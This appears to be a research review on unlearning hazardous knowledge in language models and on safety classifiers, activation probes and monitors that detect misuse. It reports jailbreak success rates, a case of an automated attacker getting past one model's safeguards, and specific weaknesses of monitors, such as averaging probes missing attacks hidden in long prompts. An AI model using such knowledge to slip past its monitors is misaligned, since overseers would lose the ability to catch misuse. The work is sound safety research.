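An August 2026 forum study compared six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other groups had made and released. All six were meant to lack the knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests. Two added ILU, which is meant to help unlearning survive later fine-tuning. IDK-AP is an "I don't know" method. The study measured refusals on harmful requests from AdvBench. Guessing scores about 25% on both knowledge tests in the table.

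| Version | Refuses harmful requests | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 73.2% | – |
| ILU-RMU | 98% | 34.0% | 65.3% |
| RMU | less often than the original | 28.1% | 62.5% |
| IDK-AP | 0% | 35.2% | 47.3% |
| NPO | text too broken to score | 26.8% | 54.6% |
| NPO-ILU | text too broken to score | 27.2% | 54.7% |
| GradDiff | text too broken to score | 26.4% | 24.9% |

The two NPO versions answered more than half of the MMLU questions correctly but couldn't write coherent text. MMLU is a multiple-choice test that compares the probabilities of four answers, so a model never has to write a sentence. A developer who checked only WMDP and MMLU would have judged both versions a reasonable success.

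ILU-RMU and IDK-AP are the most useful pair to compare. Their WMDP-Bio scores are almost the same, but the ILU-RMU model refuses as often as the original, while the IDK-AP model complies with most of the harmful requests. If a model needed this biology in order to refuse, both should refuse less often. AdvBench is a limited test of this because most of its requests concern other things, such as hacking and fraud. The ILU-RMU result shows that a model can lose ready access to hazardous biology and still refuse harmful requests in general, but such a model may not refuse, or even recognize, a request for help with a pathogen.

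The study also tested whether unlearning merely hides knowledge behind refusal. Only ILU-RMU had a refusal direction clean enough for the test. Ablating it cut refusals from 98% to 0%, but accuracy on WMDP-Bio did not recover, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. Ablating control directions had no effect on accuracy either. In ILU-RMU, then, refusal and the suppression of knowledge are separate, so a developer can lose either one and keep the other.

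The study covered only one released version per method, so it can't show whether a method or the settings its makers chose caused a given result. It also didn't test whether the versions refused harmless requests, so the 98% could partly reflect indiscriminate caution.

### Loss of the concept or ordinary wear

Unlearning could have stopped IDK-AP from refusing by damaging its concept of harm. It may instead have weakened the tendency to refuse while leaving the concept intact, as happens after harmless fine-tuning.

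As a control, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, trained four small chat models on medical instructions without trying to make them forget anything. On one set of plainly harmful questions, harmful compliance rose from between 1% and 9% to between 13% and 19%. Most unlearning methods also train on useful examples, so they can be expected to cause a similar rise. Refusal fell much further in IDK-AP, but harmless fine-tuning has also made a model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests.

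The direction in which unlearning pushes the activations also matters. *Beyond Forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) modified RMU so that it adds a chosen direction to the original activations on hazardous text, or removes one from them. Unlearning with an added random direction barely changed refusals in Llama 3 8B Instruct, but unlearning that removed the refusal direction made the model stop refusing. The method also changed other behaviours. Adding a direction for truthfulness to Mistral 7B cut its WMDP score from 55.7% to 25.0% and raised its accuracy on a test of common misconceptions from 28.2% to 34.1%, while a random direction left that accuracy almost unchanged.

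A random direction does little to refusal because it is nearly at right angles to any particular direction. For a random *u* and a fixed *v*, both of length 1 in *d* dimensions, Dang and colleagues show that

|*u · v*| ≤ *ε* with probability at least 1 − 2*e*^(−(*d* − 1)*ε*²/2)

Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so with *ε* = 0.05 the probability is at least 1 − 2*e*^−5.12, or about 98.8%. Nearly all of the push is therefore perpendicular to the refusal direction.

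These results favour wear, or at least side effects of training, over lost factual knowledge as the reason a model stops refusing. They don't rule out damage to the concept of harm, because IDK-AP lost a good deal of general knowledge along with its refusals, and whatever caused that could have damaged the concept too.

A researcher could separate the two explanations by applying the original model's harmfulness probes, without retraining them, to the unlearned model and to a control trained for the same amount on the retain set alone. If the unlearned model had only lost its tendency to refuse, the probes should do worse mainly at the end of the prompt, as they do after harmless fine-tuning. If the concept were gone, they should also fail at the end of the instruction, and fitting new probes should not help.

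The requests would have to include matched pairs from the erased subject. For RMU, the researcher should also probe the layers before the junk appears. If training succeeds completely, every hazardous token has the activation *cu* at the layer where the junk appears, so a probe there gives all of them the same score, whatever the user wants. The earlier layers could still represent differences in what the user wants.

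No published study seems to have made this measurement. Li and colleagues fit probes to their unlearned models, but only to see whether the answers to WMDP questions were still readable. The probes did slightly better than guessing. The forum study looked for refusal directions and did not probe for harmfulness.

### Safe answers that come from ignorance

A falling rate of harmful answers can mislead, because a model also gives fewer of them when it knows less. In *SoSBENCH*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish a model's ignorance from its refusal. SoSBench contains 3,000 harmful requests from six sciences. They took hazardous substances and concepts from official regulations and often replaced their common names with technical ones. They told the model that wrote the requests to make them look innocent to a layperson but harmful to an expert.

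Recognizing a harmful request does take some technical knowledge here. A model that can't identify a formula as that of an explosive may not recognize that a question about it is harmful. But identifying the substance takes much less knowledge than making it. GPT-4.1 judged that 9.8% of the requests took professional-level knowledge to understand, while 56.8% took expert knowledge to answer.

More knowledge of a field did not make models safer, either. BioMistral, a model specialized in biology, gave harmful answers to 91.5% of the requests. Jiang and colleagues suspect that specialized training weakens a model's tendency to refuse, or that developers don't follow it with enough safety training.

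For five models, the researchers followed up on the safe answers by asking each model whether it knew enough to answer harmless questions about the technical terms in the request. They attributed the safe answer to safety training if the model answered yes, and to ignorance if it answered no. The first three columns give shares of all answers, and the last gives the share of safe answers attributed to ignorance.

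| Model | Harmful | Safe, claims to know | Safe, claims not to know | Ignorance among safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 84.0% | 13.4% | 2.6% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.8% | 54.7% | 2.5% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 52.9% | 8.7% | 14% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.8% | 61.0% | 4.2% | 6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 14.1% | 76.5% | 9.4% | 11% |

Most safe answers thus came from models that reported knowing the subject. The split relies on these self-reports, so a model that overstated its knowledge would make ignorance look rarer than it is. A model may also be familiar with a term without being able to carry out a dangerous procedure that involves it.

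Jiang and colleagues also tested two models after RMU. In Mixtral 8x7B, harmful answers to biology requests fell from 79.2% to 57.2%. In the other five sciences, the rate moved by no more than three percentage points in either direction and rose slightly on balance, so the overall drop from 80.6% to 77.5% came entirely from biology. In Zephyr 7B, the biology rate fell only from 93.0% to 87.0%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to weaker performance in biology. RMU seems to have made the models less knowledgeable about biology without making them better at refusing. Refusal didn't get much worse in the other subjects, but these models refused so rarely to begin with that it couldn't have fallen far.

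### The ripple effect

Researchers normally use RMU to remove a model's knowledge of a particular subject. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024), Zhang, Yang and colleagues used RMU and similar methods to remove harmful answers of all kinds. They trained models to forget harmful answers to 100 requests from HarmBench, then tested them on 100 different harmful requests. In what they called a ripple effect, the forgetting spread to the new requests. For instance, a model that had unlearned how to steal also stopped explaining how to build a bomb.

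The table compares RMU with ordinary refusal training and with Safe Unlearning, which combines an NPO-style loss with examples of refusals. The two attack columns give the share of unseen harmful requests that succeeded, either with ten handwritten jailbreaks or with a compliant opening already written into the model's response. XSTest again measures over-refusal.

| Model | Training | Jailbreak prompts | Compliant opening | Over-refusal |
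|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | no defence | 67.8% | 87% | 4.0% |
| | refusal training | 54.3% | 88% | 4.4% |
| | RMU | 0.5% | 0% | 11.6% |
| | Safe Unlearning | 0.8% | 0% | 29.6% |
| Mistral 7B | no defence | 74.2% | 92% | 2.8% |
| | refusal training | 27.3% | 85% | 5.6% |
| | RMU | 14.6% | 3% | 2.0% |
| | Safe Unlearning | 1.7% | 0% | 7.2% |

Training a model to forget how to shoplift can't remove its knowledge of the chemistry of explosives. Zhang and colleagues define harmful knowledge broadly, as everything that goes into a harmful answer, and note that such answers share phrases and steps whatever the crime. The training probably suppressed a common way of answering harmful requests, much like the one that pruning disables. If so, the ripple effect mostly reflects a change in the model's propensity to give harmful answers, and is little help in working out how to erase facts.

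One clue about recognition is that the original Llama's activations for harmful and harmless answers fell into separate clusters, even when the researchers left out the questions. Unlearning could spread from answers about theft to answers about bombs because the model already represented them as similar. Unlearning spread less to open-ended requests, such as one for a post arguing that disabled people burden the economy. Such a post has no standard steps and may share little wording with instructions for a crime.

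### Forgetting everything except one subject

Sasaki and colleagues turned the problem around. Listing every harmful thing a model should forget is hopeless, so they listed what a medical or mathematical model should keep and made it forget the rest. They let the model generate text *x* and trained it to minimize the average of log *p*(*x*), while training it normally on the subject to keep. For text of *T* tokens and a vocabulary of *V* words, the average equals

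KL(*p* ‖ uniform) − *T* log *V*

where KL measures how far the model's predictions are from giving every word the same probability. The second part is constant, so training pushes the predictions towards pure chance. With a vocabulary of four words, a model that gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has an average log *p* of −0.94 per token. A model that gives each word 0.25 has −1.39, the lowest possible value.

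In Llama 3.2 1B, the training cut the success rate of jailbreaks on one test set from 52.5% to zero. Medical ability stayed close to the original, but accuracy on maths word problems fell from 13.1% to 0.5%. The refusals come from the surrounding software, not from a decision by the model. The software returns a fixed sentence, "I can't answer the instruction," whenever the model's predictions are close to uniform, so a question about the French Revolution could get the same reply as one about a bomb.

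This is close to the limit of refusal based on unfamiliarity, and it has the same weakness. Sasaki and colleagues found that after the forgetting, the model could still answer general questions close to medicine, such as those about health and care. A question about which drug would kill a patient without leaving a trace is also close to medicine. Their harmful test questions lay far from the medical ones in the model's activations, so the good results don't show how the model would handle harmful questions about medicine itself.

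### Different losses for toxicity and for facts

RMU works on some facts but hardly at all on toxicity. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* reports that an RMU-style loss reduced toxic output by only 2% to 3% in models with seven or eight billion parameters. The researchers then fitted toxicity probes at several layers of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the directions changed a lot from layer to layer, with most cosines below 0.5. A push at one layer would miss much of this. Their own loss works at nine layers at once:

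*L* = average over toxic texts of the sum over layers *i* of (*hᵢ · vᵢ*)²

Here *hᵢ* is the activation at the last token and *vᵢ* is the toxicity direction at that layer. The loss is zero when the activations on toxic text are at right angles to all these directions. Training with this loss reduced toxic output by 6% to 24%.

For dangerous facts, the researchers kept RMU's random target but compared directions instead of distances, and let training adjust the balance between forgetting and retaining. This gave the best trade-off in three of four models. In Llama 3.1 8B it failed, with a combined score of zero, because general knowledge had dropped to about the level of guessing.

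The toxicity loss is directly relevant to recognition because *vᵢ* is the direction a probe uses to tell toxic text from harmless text. Erasing facts about viruses may leave a model's representation of harm intact, but this method reduces toxic output by shrinking the signal that marks text as toxic. Some separation could remain, since the loss moves toxic text without moving harmless text to the same place, and other directions may carry the same information. The researchers measured the toxicity of the models' output and how much general knowledge the models kept, but did not test whether they could still identify insults.

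## What a classifier, critic or monitor needs to know

A developer who removes hazardous knowledge from a chat model can use another system to recognize harm. Anthropic and Google already run classifiers alongside their chat models to catch dangerous requests, and these classifiers may have knowledge that the chat model lacks. Existing classifiers suggest that recognizing a dangerous subject takes far less knowledge than mastering it, although a more capable person or model has to define the harm first. Judging individual requests within the subject seems to take more expertise than recognizing the subject.

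### Filtering out text about weapons

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data at Anthropic. They had no labelled documents, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. It produced the harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version trained only to be helpful produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a test of weapons-related knowledge. The examples of harm therefore came from a model that could write about weapons and did not refuse to.

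The researchers compared several classifiers by their F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged documents that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 when given a constitution (a written account of what counts as harmful) and asked to flag violations. A much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94.

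These scores depend on how common harmful documents are in the test. Suppose a classifier flags 94% of harmful documents and 6% of harmless ones. On a test set with 1,000 of each, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.94. If only one document in a thousand is harmful, then among a million documents the classifier flags 940 harmful ones and 59,940 harmless ones. Its precision drops to about 0.015 and its F1 to about 0.03.

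The classifier that did best on the synthetic test was disappointing at filtering real data. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so the researchers scanned it with the small model and, in one version, added Sonnet as a second step. Training on data filtered by the two-step version slightly raised the trained model's accuracy on WMDP instead of lowering it. When the small model did the filtering alone, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the trained model's advantage over guessing (25%). Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that harm is easier to learn from labelled examples than from a prompt.

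Another classifier used a "canary" model that the researchers had fine-tuned on harmful documents. It flagged any document that the canary predicted much better than an ordinary model did. This method scored below both the prompted Sonnet and the small fine-tuned model. Evidently, a model can be good at predicting dangerous text without being as good at separating it from harmless text.

### Recognizing medicine with a small model

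Rathi and Radford needed labels for individual tokens, which are harder to get than labels for documents. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's activations into thousands of simpler features. Claude 3.5 Haiku described each feature in words, and Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the medical ones. The researchers then discarded features with unreliable descriptions, which left 600. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. This can label the whole phrase "insert the catheter" instead of just "catheter".

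They then trained small language models that read text in both directions, because the words after "virus" may show whether it is biological or digital. They fitted a linear probe to each. A pair of models with 61 million parameters each, one for each direction, scored an F1 of 0.880 on web documents, compared with 0.812 for a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters. Their largest version reached 0.894.

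They also tested whether training on more medical text helps the classifier, by retraining the 61-million-parameter pair with half of its text taken from biomedical papers. This barely changed F1, which went from 0.880 to 0.877 on web documents and from 0.830 to 0.834 on a mixed set of papers and web pages. The original pair's training text already included some medicine from educational web pages, so this doesn't show that a model could do without medical text entirely.

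Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole sentences or documents, and each token inherited that label. Classifiers trained on these rough labels were only slightly worse than those trained on precise ones. Rathi and Radford also trained a weak classifier on a 13-million-parameter model and used its labels to train a larger one. The larger classifier outperformed the weak one on tokens but not on whole documents, so a classifier can sometimes be more accurate than the labels it learned from. But when they randomly flipped some of the final filter's decisions, even a small increase in errors made filtering noticeably less effective.

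Their labelling still relied on models far more capable than the ones they were training. They point out that this will be harder to arrange for the largest models, since a frontier developer may have no stronger model to label the data with. That may not matter much for deciding what counts as medicine, but it matters more for a definition of harm that only an expert could apply.

### From self-critique to separate classifiers

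A model can also judge its own answers. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model answer harmful requests, criticize each answer according to a written principle, and rewrite it. They trained the model on the rewritten answers. Then they had a model compare pairs of answers by similar principles and used its choices as the reward for further training.

The writer and the critic have the same knowledge in this design. If filtering had removed hazardous knowledge from the writer, the critic would lack it too, though it could still object to the request's purpose. Self-critique also requires a model that will discuss harm and judge it accurately, and changes other than filtering can interfere with either. After Orgad and colleagues pruned models to prevent harmful answers, the models often refused to analyse harm at all, and pruning refusal from Qwen2.5 14B left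 its judgments of harm close to guessing.

Anthropic's later work kept the written principles but used separate models to do the judging. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the chat model. Language models wrote the training examples from a constitution, so people had to describe the harm but not write each example.

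Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, improved on this design with a constitution about weapons. They replaced the earlier system's two classifiers, one for requests and one that saw only the answers, with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. An answer such as "yes, but double the amount" may be harmless or dangerous depending on the question, and even extensive knowledge of chemistry would not help a classifier tell which if it hadn't seen the question.

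They then reduced the compute needed by screening all traffic with a lightweight check and passing only suspicious exchanges to a better classifier. The table compares the four systems. A serious failure is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious failures per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
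| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The failure rates are uncertain because they rest on 13, 2, 5 and 1 failures, respectively. Still, the last system used a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 to guard the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the classifier didn't need to be as capable as the model it monitored.

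### Probes that read the watched model

The first step in that last system is a linear probe on the chat model's own activations. The probe adds little computation because it uses what the chat model has already computed about the meaning of the text. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

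Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange usually begins harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave each token *t* a weight that depends on the probe's current score *z* for it:

*wₜ* = exp(*zₜ*/*τ*) / sum over all tokens *s* of exp(*zₛ*/*τ*)

The constant *τ* controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. If three tokens score −2, −2 and 3 and *τ* is 1, the third gets about 99% of the weight. A "harmful" label then mostly trains the probe on the token that looks harmful, and the probe can still treat the opening as harmless. The researchers also averaged the scores of neighbouring tokens so that one odd token couldn't trigger an alarm.

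The probe stopped nearly as many attacks as the classifier built on Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the two worked better than either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. Since the probe and the classifiers were trained on much the same examples, the monitored model's activations probably contain information that a separate classifier misses.

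Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attack requests and similar but harmless ones, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Models generated the longer conversations. The table compares probes with Gemini models that were only prompted to classify requests. The last column shows a weighted error over nine test sets, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks.

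| Judge | Harmless security requests flagged | Short attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25.5% | 11.4% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1% | 8.6% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 16.0% | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 6.7% | 8.6% | 2.64% |
| Simple averaging probe | 11.4% | 13.7% | 6.18% |

Flash and Pro were slightly better than the selected probe overall, but cost more than 10,000 times as much. On short requests, the probe missed as few attacks as Flash and raised half as many false alarms on harmless security questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable model in the table, missed the most attacks. General ability doesn't give a judge information about which requests the developer wants flagged, and the experts' examples may have given the probe some of that information.

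A probe's accuracy also depends on how it combines its token scores. The probe that averaged them missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts. For example, if 10 harmful tokens score 5 and 990 harmless ones score −1, the average is −0.94, which looks harmless, while the maximum is 5. The selected probe, which uses the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, missed only 3% of these attacks. Kramár and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the 8% of cases where the probe's output was least certain. The combination had a lower error than the probe or Gemini alone, though the uncertainty was wide.

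Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters on the activations of Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. To produce the training labels, a language model divided long working sessions into single requests, actions and explanations, then labelled each piece by working through a series of policy questions over several calls. The probe was trained on about a million of these labels. It detected 93.1% of the harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that read the same text. On whole sessions, the two were nearly equal, at 94.1% for the probe and 92.6% for Kimi K3.

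This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using activations instead of text, because the probe was trained on a million labelled examples, while Kimi K3 was given only a written policy and one call per piece. On short, isolated requests from another source, Kimi K3 and two other language models did slightly better than the probe at low false-alarm rates. Much of the probe's performance seems to come from the slow, careful labelling of its training data. Alfano and colleagues also checked pieces from harmful sessions that had been labelled harmless but that the probe flagged. Many appeared to be harmful, so the probe had apparently corrected some of the labelling errors.

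A probe may need very few positive examples if the watched model already has the relevant concept. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained spam probes on 1 to 10 spam emails and 1,750 legitimate ones. Larger models tended to need fewer examples. But the study used only emails that the model classified correctly when asked, so the result doesn't cover concepts that the model lacks. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that adding a short instruction to classify the request also improved probes for malicious input, even when the instruction named only placeholder categories. Naming the real categories made the probes more precise when false alarms had to be rare.

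Filtering may make probes worse, because a probe relies on the watched model's understanding of a subject. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models still separated medicine from other subjects but had trouble separating neurology from infectious disease. A probe on a filtered model might therefore be good at detecting a forbidden subject and poor at judging requests within it. Beam doesn't settle whether filtering weakens probes, because it can still carry out cyberattacks even though its developer filtered harmful text out of the pretraining data. An automated attacker showed this by getting past Beam's safeguards on 84 of 100 harmful objectives.

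### Harms that take expertise to see

Some harmful requests, unlike threats or slurs, look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the field. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects such requests from finance, medicine and law. One asks for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the request is for help hiding risk. Another asks how to give a nutrition solution as an enema, and only someone who knows that the solution is made for intravenous use would see the danger.

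The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter guard classifier on 56,653 examples, 19,907 of them from the three fields, and then trained it again without those specialist examples. The table gives F1 scores on their test set. WildGuard is another open guard classifier.

| Judge | Requests | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.711 | 0.842 |
| WildGuard | 0.844 | 0.774 |
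| ExpGuard without specialist examples | 0.853 | 0.920 |
| ExpGuard | 0.933 | 0.927 |

Perspective API, which detects toxic language, missed almost everything, so recognizing abusive language helps little here. Specialist examples helped the classifier judge requests but made almost no difference for answers. An answer that explains how to hide the risk in a portfolio makes explicit what a short request only implies. Chua and colleagues saw something similar inside chat models, where the harmfulness signal often returned once the model was writing the harmful answer. But ExpGuard's F1 was lower on medical answers (0.862) than on financial ones (0.967), perhaps because a dangerous medical procedure can look like a normal one even when written out in full.

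The gain on requests may partly reflect familiarity with their style, because GPT-4o wrote both the training and test requests from lists of technical terms. Some labels are also debatable. One example labeled harmful is about betting on price differences between bookmakers, which the researchers say isn't always illegal. Three general-purpose language models supplied the labels, and people with banking experience checked only the financial ones. Their agreement with the models was 0.89 for requests and 0.98 for answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So general-purpose models already had enough financial expertise to label the data, and a much smaller classifier could learn from them.

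A developer could also use several specialized classifiers. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) notes that general classifiers often fail in fields where the risks look benign, and proposes sending each input to a classifier trained for the relevant type of threat. The system that routes the inputs then only has to recognize the subject, which seems easier than recognizing the harm.

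Lee and colleagues' work on token inoculation comes closest to directly varying a judge's expertise, although their judge is a chat model deciding whether to refuse. Models with more knowledge of the hazardous biology refused more selectively. The correlation was 0.68 when the training answers were several sentences long and 0.54 when they were multiple-choice letters.

The models' activations suggest why. Hazardous and ordinary virology questions overlap in the activations, with 43% of the ordinary questions inside the region that contains 90% of the hazardous ones. After standard refusal training, the model refused both kinds equally often when they were at the same position between the two groups. With token inoculation, at the hazardous end, it refused up to 100% of the hazardous questions but only about a third of the ordinary ones. Lee and colleagues infer that the model refuses according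 to the answer it would give. If that is right, a judge that couldn't work out the answer would have to rely on how the question looks.

Many requests don't require that much knowledge, since the technical ones that Jiang and colleagues collected usually took far less knowledge to understand than to answer. Spotting a dangerous flaw in a protocol is harder and more like the work of Ryle's critic, who needs some of the performer's skill.

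### An ignorant model with a knowledgeable monitor

A developer can keep the knowledge in the chat model and use its activations to judge requests, or filter the knowledge out of the chat model's training data and give it to a separate monitor. In the first design, someone who gets past the safeguards can obtain the dangerous answer from the chat model. The second design prevents this if the monitor returns only a score, because the chat model never learned the answer.

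It also adds less work than it might seem to, because filtering already requires a classifier for the subject. Chen and colleagues' filter for weapons text was a constitutional classifier, the kind of system Anthropic uses to guard its chat models. But using the same classifier twice could make both safeguards miss the same topics. Suppose the filtered model can still help with 10% of dangerous requests and the monitor misses 10%. Harmful help gets through on 1% of these requests if the failures are independent, but on 10% if the monitor misses exactly the topics that the filter missed.

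The monitor also has to judge what the ignorant model writes. After RMU unlearning, a model got 91.2% of Lee and colleagues' hazardous biology questions wrong, yet at least one of three language models identified usable hazardous details, such as procedures or quantities, in 13.8% of its answers. The monitor therefore has to distinguish dangerous information from confident nonsense, which takes more knowledge of biology than recognizing the subject.

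Keeping the knowledge in the chat model reduces the compute needed for monitoring. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the system that began with a probe used about an eighth as much compute as the one that used only separate classifiers. A developer whose filtered model supported only a crude probe might lose part of that saving, because the probe would pass more traffic to the classifier, which uses more compute. But filtering still offers some protection after a developer releases a model's weights, when anyone can run the model without the monitor.

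The two designs can also coexist. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The capable model could then monitor the public one. Nobody seems to have tried it, but a single network might do both jobs using the removable modules that Roland and colleagues developed. The virology module would be off when the network answers and on when it checks the exchange.

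There is also little evidence on how well an ignorant model would work as a monitor. Longpre and colleagues' experiments come close to testing this for toxicity, and models trained on filtered text were usually only slightly worse at detecting abuse after fine-tuning. For hazardous knowledge, no published study seems to have tested a filtered or unlearned model as a monitor. Rathi and Radford's probes come closest, but they sorted text by subject, whether or not it was harmful.

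EleutherAI's filtered and unfiltered models would suit such a test because they differ mainly in what they learned about biological threats. A researcher could fine-tune both as guard classifiers on the same labelled examples, then compare them on dangerous and legitimate questions about the same viruses. Varying the number of examples would show whether labels can make up for missing knowledge. Testing requests and answers separately would show whether the filtered model does better when the harm is explicit.
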